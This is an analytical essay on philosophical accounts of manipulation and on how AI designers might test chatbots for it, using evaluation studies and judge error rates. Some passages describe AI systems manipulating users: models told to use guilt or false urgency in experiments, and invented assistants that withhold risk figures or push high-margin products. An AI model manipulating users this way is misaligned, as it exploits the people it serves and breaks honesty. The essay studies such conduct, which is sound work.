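# Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure: three accounts of manipulation and whether an AI designer can check them

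## What an account of manipulation has to do

Manipulation, in the ethical sense, is a morally suspect way of influencing what another person thinks, feels or does. It stops short of force and differs from honest argument. Everyday examples include guilt trips between friends, misleading advertisements and confidence tricks, and regulators and AI companies now worry about chatbots that manipulate their users. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Most of their accounts belong to three families, which define manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking the person into a faulty state of mind, or putting the person under illegitimate pressure. The dispute matters to anyone who builds an AI system and wants to forbid it to manipulate, because they would need to look for different evidence under each account.

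The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X instead. He has given her reasons for X without success, and he is unwilling to threaten her. The entry lists ten other tactics he could use, each of which could be called manipulation in ordinary speech. For example, he could charm her until she wants to please him, exaggerate the merits of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, persuade her that her friends will despise her for it, or nag her. He could also wear down her trust in her own judgement so that she relies on his, which people now call gaslighting, or let her know that he will sulk and end the friendship if she does Y. But if Y is seriously immoral, making Tonya feel guilty about it may not be manipulative at all.

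These tactics have no obvious common feature. Exaggeration works only if Tonya doesn't notice it, but nagging works even on someone who knows it is happening. The philosopher Robert Noggle faced the same puzzle with eight cases of his own in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). In one, a swindler poses as a police officer. Another is the story that the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

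### Between persuasion and coercion

Accounts of manipulation usually start by placing it on a line between rational persuasion and coercion. In rational persuasion, one person offers reasons and evidence and leaves the other to weigh them. Coercion works by threats the other cannot reasonably resist. Irving's tactics seem to lie somewhere between the two. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King turned this line into a classification for medical ethics in 1986, and *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby 2012) sums up the middle category as "everything in between".

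Such a definition covers far too much. As Blumenthal-Barby points out, it would make a manipulator of a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture, and of a man who flatters his partner to cheer her up after a hard day. The standard counterexample is dressing up for a job interview. One day's clothes are poor evidence of what a candidate is like in an ordinary week, so the candidate is trying to make an impression by non-rational means, though without threatening anyone. Hardly anyone would call this manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, concludes that criteria this broad would impose needlessly strict requirements on engineers. A chatbot built to meet them would presumably have to give up a friendly tone.

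Calling the suit a harmless kind of manipulation doesn't remove the difficulty, because one still has to say what separates the harmless kind from the objectionable kind. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, observe that neither coercion nor persuasion is well understood, so a definition of manipulation as whatever is neither of them inherits both uncertainties. Their "demarcation problem" is to find a feature, or set of features, that manipulation has and neighbouring kinds of influence lack. The problem also arises in policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation, as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, with honest argument that people can authentically endorse, and it raises the question of how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

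### Which influences are manipulative, and when manipulation is wrong

The Stanford entry separates two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, if not, when and why it is wrong. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, similarly separates the question of what the word means from the question of manipulation's moral status.

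Suppose we change the story so that Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her fear and guilt until she reveals where it is. Irving clearly seems to manipulate her, but he also seems justified. Anyone who accepts both judgements must give up the idea that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Two weaker views remain. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, there is always a moral reason against it, but the lives saved can outweigh that reason. Irving should still have used a non-manipulative method if one was available. If manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, there is a presumption against it, but the bomb cancels that presumption altogether, so Irving had no moral reason to look for another method.

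Some would prefer to define manipulation as wrongful influence. Jongepier and Klenk report an objection from the philosopher Allen Wood. When people say that social media are objectionable *because* they are manipulative, they mean to offer an explanation, which would lose much of its force if "manipulative" already meant "objectionable". The definition would also create a practical problem for a designer, because a tester would have to decide whether an influence was wrong before classifying it, and would then learn nothing more from the classification. Blumenthal-Barby concludes that medical ethics should drop the word "manipulation", sort influences under descriptive labels, and judge each one separately by its effect on autonomy and by the relationship between the parties. One can follow the advice to separate description from judgment and still use the word.

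Still, an answer to the first question limits the possible answers to the second. Someone who defines manipulation as everything between persuasion and coercion, and considers it absolutely wrong, has to conclude that no influence except argument is ever permissible.

### Process and outcome

An account of manipulation can classify an influence by how it works, regardless of its effects, or by its effects on the person's beliefs, choices or welfare. The first kind of test is a process criterion, and the second is an outcome criterion.

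Jongepier and Klenk consider two outcomes that might define manipulation, harm to the person's interests and loss of autonomy, and find both inadequate. Some nudges (changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing any option) seem manipulative even though their designers mean to benefit the people they steer. Coercion also tends to damage people's interests and reduce their autonomy, so neither outcome would distinguish it from manipulation. More generally, a person can end up with a false belief or a bad purchase for many reasons, including honest bad advice and bad luck, so the outcome doesn't show whether they were manipulated.

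Some accounts don't fit neatly into this division. Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. This definition refers to a result, but an attempt counts whether or not it succeeds, so one can apply the definition without knowing how the attempt affects the target.

Someone testing a system before release has different reasons for wanting a process criterion. The system has not yet reached the users whose lives it might affect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out that testers can reliably record a model's behaviour in advance, and that attempts at manipulation can harm people whatever their impact. Research ethics also rules out inflicting real harm on volunteers to find out whether it occurs. Testers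 can measure milder outcomes before release, but the study needed 10,101 participants to do so. About two thirds of them discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with a model, and the rest read information cards instead. All of them then decided whether to act on their views, in some tasks by giving up part of a bonus payment.

The process does not reliably predict the outcome. In the public-policy conversations, a model instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, did so in 30.3% of its responses, while a model given only a hidden goal did so in 8.8%. Both changed more minds than the cards did, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. In an exploratory analysis, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of belief. So a designer who forbids such cues cannot justify the ban by assuming that they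 work, and has to argue that the attempt is objectionable in itself.

### What makes a rule checkable

A definition can be correct and still be useless to a tester. A rule is checkable if a designer can use obtainable evidence to establish that it has been broken, with known error rates. This requires a stated input, a procedure for reaching a verdict from it, and a way to count mistakes.

Depending on the account of manipulation behind it, a rule might need information about the message, the designer's aims, the objective used in training, or the state of the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) traces the competing notions of AI manipulation to four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A designer can partly identify incentives from the training objective. To assess covertness and harm, the designer needs to know what users noticed and how they fared.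 Messages are the easiest evidence to get because the designer already has them, but Klenk doubts that they are enough. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. The difference may lie in the speaker's aim, which is not directly observable.

An account of manipulation also needs a procedure for applying it. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It defines fifteen manipulative strategies, including false urgency and emotional blackmail, and adds operational rules for particular kinds of scenario. A language model acting as judge then reads each four-turn conversation, including the tested model's private reasoning, and scores every strategy from 0 to 10. The list of strategies is open to dispute, but the judge's input and task are clear. Noggle's 1996 definition is much harder to apply in this way because it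 depends on whether a consideration is relevant and whether an emotion is appropriate. He admits that there is no decision procedure for relevance and no settled criteria for which emotion fits which situation.

A rule for identifying manipulation can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an acceptable influence that the rule classes as manipulative, and a false negative is a manipulative one that it misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two corresponding measures for a model judge, sensitivity and specificity. For manipulation, sensitivity is the share of manipulative messages that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable messages that it does not flag. Estimating them requires a calibration set, a sample that both humans and the judge have labelled.

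If manipulation is rare, a rule can have high sensitivity and specificity and still be nearly useless. Suppose one message in a thousand is manipulative and sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. In 100,000 messages, the judge catches 95 of the 100 manipulative ones. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false positives. Fewer than 2% of its flags are then correct, and treating its flag rate of 5.1% as the rate of manipulation would overstate that rate about fifty times.

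Most of the flags that deployed judges raise can be false. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 model judges that monitored an educational product for faults such as incomplete or truncated answers. Before calibration, only 24 of their 4,002 flags were correct. Calibration cut the total to 88, of which 43 were correct. These faults are easier to agree on than manipulation, so a manipulation judge is unlikely to do better.

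To count a judge's errors, someone has to label the calibration set, and the labeller needs some view of what manipulation is. A labeller who thinks manipulation must be hidden will mark open nagging as acceptable, while one who thinks of it as pressure will not. The same judge would have a different error rate against each set of labels. A low error rate therefore cannot show that a rule correctly identifies manipulation.

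### Two standards for choosing a definition

Klenk distinguishes two standards for choosing among definitions of manipulation. Under the narrow standard, a definition is good if it captures all cases of manipulation and only those, whether or not anyone can use it. Under the broad standard, moral and practical considerations also count, namely the consequences of adopting the definition and whether designers and regulators can work with it.

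Two teams that start from different definitions of manipulation will probably build different systems. In 2021, the AI safety researchers Zachary Kenton and colleagues chose an inclusive definition because they thought that the more it covered, the safer the resulting design would be. They conceded that it might be too broad. Klenk criticises their choice, adding that it could burden designers with requirements aimed at things that are not manipulation.

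He leaves open how much weight practicality should have against accuracy, but a definition needs some of both. A rule against exclamation marks would be easy to enforce but would have almost nothing to do with manipulation. A tester couldn't apply a definition that depends on facts nobody can obtain, even if it fit every case.

### Eight test cases

Philosophers test definitions against cases, and eight cases are enough to separate the main accounts. Most come from the Stanford entry or from Klenk. Blumenthal-Barby discusses the surgeon and smoking warning cases at length.

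| Case | What happens | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal message | A hidden "Drink Coke" makes viewers buy the drink without their ever considering it | Manipulative |
| Surgeon | A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation says "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality" | Disputed |
| Scammer | A fraudster texts a parent, poses as their child in distress, and asks for money | Manipulative |
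| Health assistant | An AI assistant looks at a user's purchases and says the user should be ashamed of a meal | Disputed |
| Nagging | A teenager asks for a new phone, again and again, until the parent gives in | Manipulative |
| Subscription | A company makes cancelling so tiring that customers who see exactly what it is doing give up | Manipulative |
| Smoking warning | A graphic picture on a cigarette packet frightens smokers and gives them no new information | Usually acceptable |
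| Engagement feed | An algorithm picks whatever keeps people on a platform, though nobody chose its methods | Disputed |

Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like the power that the subliminal message has in this case, which is exaggerated to give one pure example of influence without deliberation. The surgeon's statement is true, but so is the alternative, and the surgeon has to put one of the two figures first. The feed is a doubtful case of manipulation because no person intended it and the system may have no intentions of its own.

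Five of the eight verdicts are firm enough to count against an account that contradicts them. An account that doesn't classify nagging as manipulation has a false negative, and one that classifies the smoking warning as manipulation has a false positive. The verdicts on the surgeon, the health assistant and the feed are not firm enough to test an account this way, so anyone who applies an account to those cases has to argue for the verdict.

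## Manipulation as bypassing reason

According to the bypassing account, manipulation works by going around a person's reasoning, while honest argument works through it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes one version of this account as the dominant view among philosophers and argues that it is false. In that version, a manipulator must either bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities. Gorin attributes its appeal to the many cases it fits and to the common moral assumption that manipulation is wrong and rational persuasion is innocent, which seems to imply that nobody could manipulate people by rational persuasion.

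Gorin's list of rational capacities is meant to be uncontroversial. People can revise their beliefs by the rules of logic, weigh options against their beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values to new information, and act on their judgement of what they have most reason to do. The word "bypass" is more problematic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers who use it don't always make clear whether they are defining manipulation or only describing it. If they are defining it, which acts count as manipulation depends heavily on how strictly one reads "bypass".

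### Influence without any deliberation

On the strictest reading, an influence bypasses reason if it changes what someone does without any input from their deliberation. The imaginary subliminal message does this, and so would hypnosis and conditioning if they were as effective as films make them look. Gorin borrows another example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean wants a colleague called Beth to work harder. The dean hires psychologists who brainwash her into having the values of an industrious scholar, without any input from her own judgement.

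The philosopher Eric Cave describes a less exotic possibility. He distinguishes a person's concerns, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from motives that operate unconsciously, and he calls influence through these unconscious motives "motive manipulation". In his example, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a friend. Halfway to the theatre, he stirs up her unconscious compulsion to check the stove, and they turn back and miss the opening. She had decided to see the play, and she learned nothing on the way that gave her a reason to change her mind. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

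If manipulation had to bypass reason entirely, there would be very little of it. The Stanford entry observes that none of Irving's ten tactics would qualify. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do and takes the guilt into account. A parent who gives in to nagging has often weighed the price of a phone against another month of requests. Of the five test cases with firm verdicts, the strict reading gets only two right, the subliminal message and the smoking warning. It misses the manipulation by the nagging teenager, the subscription that is exhausting to cancel, and the scammer, whose victim may reason sensibly from a false belief.

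In one of Gorin's cases, the manipulator needs his victims to reason. Jones is running for president and cannot win without religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes Scripture whenever he presents his policies. Voters infer that he is like them. They want such a president, so they count this as a reason to vote for him, and some of them do. Jones would have had no use for the quotations if he had thought his audience incapable of that inference. He does seem to have manipulated these voters, but he did so by engaging their rational capacities.

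One response is to require only that the person not consciously notice the influence, which leads to the hidden-influence account. The other is to accept that the person deliberates and object to what goes into the deliberation.

### Non-rational factors in deliberation

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The Stanford entry uses this remark to introduce a looser reading of "bypass". On this reading, a manipulator bypasses *rational* deliberation by adding something non-rational to it, even if the person still deliberates.

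In her work on medical ethics, Blumenthal-Barby divides influence that does not work by argument into two kinds, reason-bypassing and reason-countering. Reason-bypassing influence takes effect without engaging the person's reasoning, as when a patient stays with a default. Reason-countering influence leaves the reasoning in place but sets something against it, such as a strong emotion or desire. A guilt trip is more like reason-countering, since Tonya can see that she has good reasons to do Y while the guilt pulls her the other way. A definition limited to literal bypassing therefore leaves out a large part of what people complain about, which the looser reading helps to cover.

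But the looser reading would make many ordinary and decent influences manipulative, because they also add something non-rational. Examples are the smoking warning, the job candidate's suit, and a graphic film about texting at the wheel that tells drivers nothing new. Another is an appeal to the Golden Rule, where people ask someone to imagine how an action would feel to the person affected and may be relying more on feeling than on fact.

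Klenk adds a counterexample that doesn't involve emotion. Once people have judged a speaker credible, they accept most of what the speaker says without consciously working through the evidence for each statement, so in one sense testimony bypasses their reasoning. Mental shortcuts raise the same problem. Someone who chooses between two options by picking the one they recognize skips deliberation, but the shortcut is rational as long as recognition correlates with the quality they are looking for. If skipping conscious deliberation were enough for manipulation, a chatbot would manipulate every user who believed a correct answer without checking it.

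A defender might reply that this picture of reason is too narrow, since fear can be a rational response to a real danger, and guilt to a real wrong. If reason includes fitting emotions, then the smoking warning and the Golden Rule engage reason and the objection fails. But the definition then loses most of its content, because it has to be supplemented with an account of which emotional appeals are fitting. As the Stanford entry remarks, this is close to the question that the idea of bypassing was supposed to answer. For example, Tonya's guilt may be fitting if Irving makes her feel guilty about a cruel plan, but it probably isn't if he makes her feel guilty about spending an evening without him, and the idea of bypassing reason doesn't help us distinguish the two cases.

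The bypassing account therefore leaves out guilt trips and nagging if it is read strictly, and condemns a good deal of decent moral persuasion if it is read loosely. Widening "reason" avoids the second problem, but only by relying on a separate theory of which emotions are appropriate. Philosophers even disagree about whether guilt trips bypass reason. The strict reading implies that they don't, but Klenk treats a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into giving to charity as a clear case of bypassing, because he takes bypassing to mean skipping conscious deliberation and thinks emotional appeals do that.

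### How much reflection is enough

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, tries to avoid the dilemma with a threshold. Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls a statement or action manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate before choosing. In a 2015 draft of the article, Sunstein rejects the same definition without the word "sufficiently" because it would count a friend's cheerful description of an option as manipulative.

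On this definition, manipulation comes in degrees. A subliminal advertisement is meant to bypass deliberation altogether, while a slanted description only biases it. The standard is objective, so it depends on whether the influence in fact engaged the person's capacities enough, not on whether the person believes it did. The word "sufficiently" in the definition refers only to the amount of deliberation, so police officers who trick a kidnapper still manipulate him even though they are justified.

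Sunstein deliberately leaves open how much is sufficient and works through examples. Suppose officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change a habit. If the risk is one in 100,000, tripling it means two more deaths in every 100,000 people. The warning is true, but people who saw the absolute figures might not be much concerned. Sunstein thinks one can reasonably call this manipulation, at least of a mild kind. He leans against calling it manipulation when officials tell households how much they lose by wasting energy instead of how much they would gain by saving it. People react more strongly to losses, but he argues that they can still assess the overall effect.

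Then he considers banks that urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, which was expensive. The technique is the same, but here he finds the charge of manipulation reasonable, and he mentions the effort to cause alarm, the banks' self-interest and the harm to customers. Yet the energy message and the overdraft message seem to engage deliberation about equally. The clearest difference between them is who gains, which is not part of the definition. His verdicts must therefore depend partly on something other than how much people reflect.

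The threshold also needs a baseline. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), Dowding and Oprea criticise many philosophical accounts for ignoring how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. Almost every advertisement, sermon and family conversation leaves deliberation insufficiently engaged by the standard of an ideal reasoner. If the baseline is instead how well people usually deliberate, a practice could meet the threshold just because everyone has got used to it.

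Sunstein admits that his definition may not cover everything. Some judgements are properly automatic, such as an immediate liking for a food. Someone who uses vivid pictures to change that liking may be manipulating, even though the judgement didn't call for deliberation. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover every case and offers two quite different accounts. By May 2026 he had made trickery part of the definition. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he defines manipulation as "a form of trickery" that shows no respect for people's ability to think a choice through for themselves. To illustrate, he jokes to the interviewer that he worked on the book for 15 years, has two children and two dogs, and doesn't know how he will cope if people don't like it. Because the joke is an obvious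 guilt trip, it shows disrespect for the listener's judgement more clearly than it shows trickery.

### Impairing a person's response to reasons

Other philosophers think manipulation works against reason without necessarily bypassing it. On their view, the manipulator interferes with how well someone responds to reasons. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that affect a person's deliberation for the worse. An appeal to the Golden Rule is not manipulative on this account. Imagining oneself on the receiving end of an action is not an argument, but it usually helps people notice something relevant, so it doesn't make their deliberation worse. The smoking warning isn't manipulative either, if smokers know the danger but give it too little weight.

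Gorin thinks that even this kind of view leaves something out, because people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell an acquaintance an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends that time giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he led her to believe was well supported, and his help improved her deliberation. But Gorin argues that if she later read about the plot in his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.

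One objection to this verdict is that he was only preparing to deceive her. In Gorin's other case, Candidate Green cares only about global warming and adopts whatever popular positions will get her elected. Gorin stipulates that these positions are also correct, so voters who choose her because of them do so for good reasons. However, most of those voters oppose her climate policies, which she avoids making central to her campaign, so she arguably keeps a relevant reason from them. The man with the journal is therefore the better counterexample to the claim that manipulation always makes someone's reasoning worse.

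In 2018 Gorin proposed that manipulation is "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not it damages anyone's rationality. This moves the fault from the victim's thinking to how the manipulator chooses what to say. The man in the story would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had built trust faster. Klenk's indifference account develops a similar idea.

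The philosopher Massimo Renzo gives the most detailed version in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021). He distinguishes the reasons people actually have from their apparent reasons, the ones they seem to have. A manipulator intentionally makes the two differ. As a result, the victim either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason, like someone who supports an anti-discrimination policy only to impress the boss. In Renzo's main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca reasonably concludes that she must kill Clint.

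Renzo's manipulator, Al, needs Bianca to deliberate. If he had knocked her unconscious, he would have stopped her from responding to her reasons, but nobody would call that manipulation. The harder she tries to do the right thing on the evidence he has given her, the further she goes wrong. In a 2025 paper quoted in the Stanford entry, Renzo defines manipulation partly by this exploitation of a person's capacity for agency. His view also explains the election case well, since Jones gives voters the false impression that he shares their faith and lets them reason from there.

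The Stanford entry raises the question of which reasons count in all these views. Philosophers distinguish objective and subjective reasons, moral and prudential ones, and several other sorts, and the choice among them affects which acts count as manipulation. In another of Gorin's cases, Jacques believes in God and also believes that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who hopes to inherit Jacques's money, shows him the best arguments for atheism. Jacques finds them convincing and kills himself. He responded correctly to a reason if we judge by his own beliefs and values, but James led him badly astray if we judge by what Jacques really had reason to do.

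Both standards have problems. If only the person's own beliefs and values count, James did not impair Jacques's reasoning, and influencers are free to exploit any foolish belief that people already hold. Using objective reasons instead requires someone to decide what people have reason to do, and that person may mistake an unusual choice for a manipulated one.

Nagging remains hard to classify on either standard. A teenager who keeps asking for a phone gives the parent a genuine reason to buy it, namely that the asking will stop. A parent who gives in may be responding accurately to that reason. Renzo distinguishes changing the circumstances, which creates new reasons, from distorting how another person sees the reasons already there. He doubts that these belong to a single kind, and his 2021 account covers only distortion. He mentions psychological pressure as one possible means of distortion,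 so the account might still cover a parent too worn down to think clearly, but it would not obviously cover one who has thought about it and wants some peace.

### What a designer would have to observe

A rule based on the strict reading would be fairly easy to check because it would cover so little. A tester can check a video for frames too short to see, or a recording for speech too quiet to hear. EU law already bans some subliminal techniques in AI systems. But a chatbot's reply is text the user can read and think about, so it would hardly ever break the rule. Including Cave's unconscious motives would make the rule cover more cases but also make it much harder to enforce. The tester would need to know about the user's compulsion to check the stove, which even the user may not know about.

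On the looser reading, the tester has to find out what moved the user and then decide whether it was a rational consideration. The tester cannot determine this from the text. Suppose the health assistant says that a user should be ashamed of a meal. One user takes the remark as a blunt reminder of a diet they have chosen, while another orders a salad the next day only to avoid feeling ashamed again. The tester could ask them, but Sunstein points out that people often don't fully understand where their choices come from.

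Under Sunstein's threshold, the same message may count as manipulation for one person and not for another. He notes that an advertising campaign can work on some people almost entirely through automatic reactions while it makes others think. A designer could instead check the conditions for reflection. A tester can observe whether a message states the facts that bear on the choice, whether the user has time to consider it, and whether the system answers follow-up questions honestly, but would still have to decide how much of this is sufficient.

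Renzo's bomb example shows why watching the user's reasoning would not be enough to apply a reasons-tracking view. He compares it with one variant in which an optical illusion gives Bianca the same false evidence, and another in which Al sincerely believes what he tells her. Bianca reasons equally well in all three cases, and she cannot tell Al's plot from his honest mistake. Even a tester who recorded every step of a user's deliberation could not identify manipulation without also knowing what the user actually had reason to do and whether the system misled them on purpose.

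The first of these is sometimes available. If a shopping assistant says an offer ends tonight, the company can look up whether that is true. It can also compare a stated price or dose with the correct one. No such record exists for a user deciding whether to leave a partner or change careers. The second is harder still, because it is unclear whether an AI system has purposes in the relevant sense.

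### Emotional language as a proxy

Emotional language is an obvious but fallible sign of bypassing. A designer might look for it because the real evidence is so hard to get and a simple classifier can detect emotional language. Two invented messages show how this can go wrong.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a pain is spreading from their chest down their left arm, but that it will probably pass. The assistant replies, "Please don't wait. This is frightening, and it should be. People die of heart attacks because they hope the pain will go away. Call an ambulance now." Another assistant, which sells food supplements, tells a healthy customer, "Adults who do not take this supplement are three times as likely to develop the condition. A subscription costs $30 a month." The claim is true, and the risk is one in 100,000 with the supplement and three in 100,000 without it. The company's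 system leaves out those figures because customers who see them don't subscribe.

The classifier flags the first message, which mentions death, calls the situation frightening and pleads with the user. This is a false positive on any reasonable version of the account, because the fear fits the danger and the message gives the user the reason for acting. The second message is a false negative. It passes because it contains no emotional words, but it relies on the same alarming use of relative risk that Sunstein counts as mild manipulation, this time for the seller's profit.

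A better list of words would not solve the problem, because the same message can deserve a different verdict in a different situation. If the first user had described a sore elbow after tennis, the same reply would be needlessly terrifying. If the supplement cut a common and serious risk to a third, the sales message could be useful information. Klenk draws the same conclusion from the definition's failure. Since an appeal to emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, he thinks emotional words or patterns of text are unlikely to be reliable signs of it.

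The two messages show what kind of evidence the classifier lacks. A judge that reads the whole conversation can see the user's symptoms and recognise that the fear is appropriate. For the sales message, the tester also has to look up the size of the risk, which the conversation does not contain. Two invented examples cannot show how often the proxy fails. Emotional words may well be more common in manipulative messages than in others, and a designer could measure this on a labelled sample.

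## Manipulation as hidden influence

On the hidden-influence account, people are manipulated when something affects their choice without their noticing. It is a version of the bypassing idea, because people cannot weigh an influence they haven't noticed. It also doesn't require deciding which emotions and considerations count as rational, because it depends only on what the person was aware of. Klenk calls it perhaps the most influential idea about manipulation and notes that policy documents use it.

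### From Ware to online manipulation

The political theorist Alan Ware (1981) gave an early version of this account in *The Concept of Manipulation*. He complained that political scientists had hardly studied manipulation, although accusations of it were common. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, lists Ware's four conditions for saying that A has manipulated B. First, A changes B's values, B's choices or the reasons behind them. Second, A does this by restricting B's alternatives or by "structuring" them, for example by withholding information. Third, B either doesn't know how A is affecting the choice or doesn't understand it. Fourth, people would normally hold someone in A's position morally responsible for the results. Ware thought that B's ignorance distinguished manipulation from other forms of power.

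The philosopher Alan Strudler proposed a narrower test in *Deception Unraveled* (2005). He described manipulation as changing a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". According to the Stanford entry, he offered this as a sufficient condition, not a complete definition. Because of the word "only", influence that would have worked just as well on someone who knew about it doesn't meet the condition, even if the person didn't know.

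The best-known version dates from the aftermath of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a data firm was accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their "inner demons". In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. It must affect people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily discover if they tried to work out what was shaping their decision. The manipulator must also act intentionally and exploit weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. Unlike Strudler, they don't require that the influence would fail if the person found out.

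They argue that this explains why people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played". Someone who has been coerced resents the threat but knows why they gave in, whereas someone who has been manipulated finds that they didn't understand their own motives. A manipulator can cause this by deceiving someone. For example, you could get your partner to clean the house by lying that their mother is about to visit. But a manipulator can also influence someone's desires and emotions without giving them a false belief, as long as the person doesn't notice.

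The account also has a theoretical attraction, which Klenk (2021) explains in *(Online) manipulation* before rejecting the account. If a person sees the influence and willingly goes along with it, it is hard to say what is wrong. If they see it and do not willingly go along, the case begins to look like coercion. Open manipulation therefore seems not to be a separate category. Defining manipulation as hidden avoids this difficulty, because persuasion and coercion both happen in the open.

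### What exactly is hidden

To turn the account into a rule, a designer has to decide what users must be able to notice. Suppose a shop has instructed its chatbot to promote the mattress with the highest profit margin, and the chatbot truthfully tells a customer who is choosing a mattress that most customers in the area bought that one. The chatbot could conceal the attempt to influence the customer, the aim behind it, the psychological mechanism it relies on, or the fact that a machine wrote the message.

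A rule against hidden attempts would require the chatbot to make clear that it is recommending something. A tester could check this by reading the conversation. However, the mattress remark would pass once the chatbot added "I'd go for this one", even if the customer took that for disinterested advice.

If the rule covers aims, the chatbot must also disclose that the shop earns more from this model. To check this, the tester has to compare the conversation with the shop's instructions. That is feasible when somebody has written the aim down, but much harder when the system has learned during training to favour whatever sells, because the aim may not be written anywhere.

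A rule about mechanisms would require the chatbot to explain that it mentioned the neighbours because people tend to copy them. Hardly any honest adviser does this. Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Defenders of the hidden-influence account answer that a rough understanding is enough. Smokers can see that health officials want to put them off by informing and disgusting them. It would be different if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to get smokers to drink instead. This answer is sensible, but it supports a rule about aims better than one about mechanisms, because the psychology is the same in both cases and only the aim differs.

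The easiest rule to check concerns the source, since a tester only has to see whether the system identifies itself as an AI. But as Klenk points out, this reading implies that any undeclared AI-generated influence is manipulative. An unlabelled reminder to take a prescribed medicine would break the rule if a language model had written it. The rule would also miss what is hidden from the mattress customer, who may know they are talking to a chatbot but not know about the profit margin.

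Whichever rule the designer chooses, checking Susser and colleagues' condition also requires evidence about users, because it depends on what they noticed or could easily have found out. A tester could interview people after the conversation and ask what the chatbot was trying to get them to do, but the timing of the question would matter. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that people can know they are being manipulated in one sense and not in another. Someone may say in a survey that social media feeds are designed to keep them scrolling, yet not think about this at all while scrolling. A tester would count the influence as open based on the survey, but might not after asking the same person in the middle of a session.

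### Hidden intentions and open nagging

Some philosophers think influence can be manipulative even when it is visible, as long as the intention behind it is hidden. Bělohrad (2019) argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation essentially involves deceiving people about the manipulator's intentions. Othello, for instance, knows that Iago is advising him but believes the advice comes from a friend.

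In *On the concept of political manipulation* (2022), the political theorist Gregory Whitfield takes a similar view of manipulation in politics. One of the cases he starts from is a lobbying organisation that makes its leaflets look like utility bills so that people will open them. He defines manipulation as trying to make someone want or do something other than what they seem inclined to do, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's intentions.

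Nagging is the obvious counterexample. In Noggle's version, a child pesters a parent for ice cream, and what the child wants is obvious. Teenagers who press a friend to smoke are also open about what they want. Whitfield sometimes requires only "plausible deniability", but Noggle objects that this leaves open how plausible the denial must be, and to whom. Deniability also seems irrelevant, since the nagging would be no less manipulative if the child announced, "I'm going to keep asking until you give in".

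Bělohrad accepts that people sometimes see through a manipulator. His test is whether the manipulator could state the intention openly and still succeed. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, replies with cases in which everyone understands what is happening. In one, a mother objects to a trivial decision that is none of her business by reminding her daughter how much she suffered to raise her. The daughter sees what her mother is doing but still feels guilty. In another, a man who doesn't feel like doing a maths problem tells his vain friend that he finds it too hard. The friend knows that flattery is his own weak spot, but solves the problem anyway.

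Bělohrad's other defence is to classify such open cases as coercion. Cohen thinks this gives absurd results. He says drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to charm doctors into prescribing their products. The doctors know why the representatives are there, and the charm still works, but nobody would say that it forces them to write prescriptions. If it did, they would not be to blame for prescribing the wrong drug. Cohen adds that people usually have more control over their response to an influence they can see. So if open flattery were coercive, hidden flattery should be even more coercive, and all manipulation would count as coercion.

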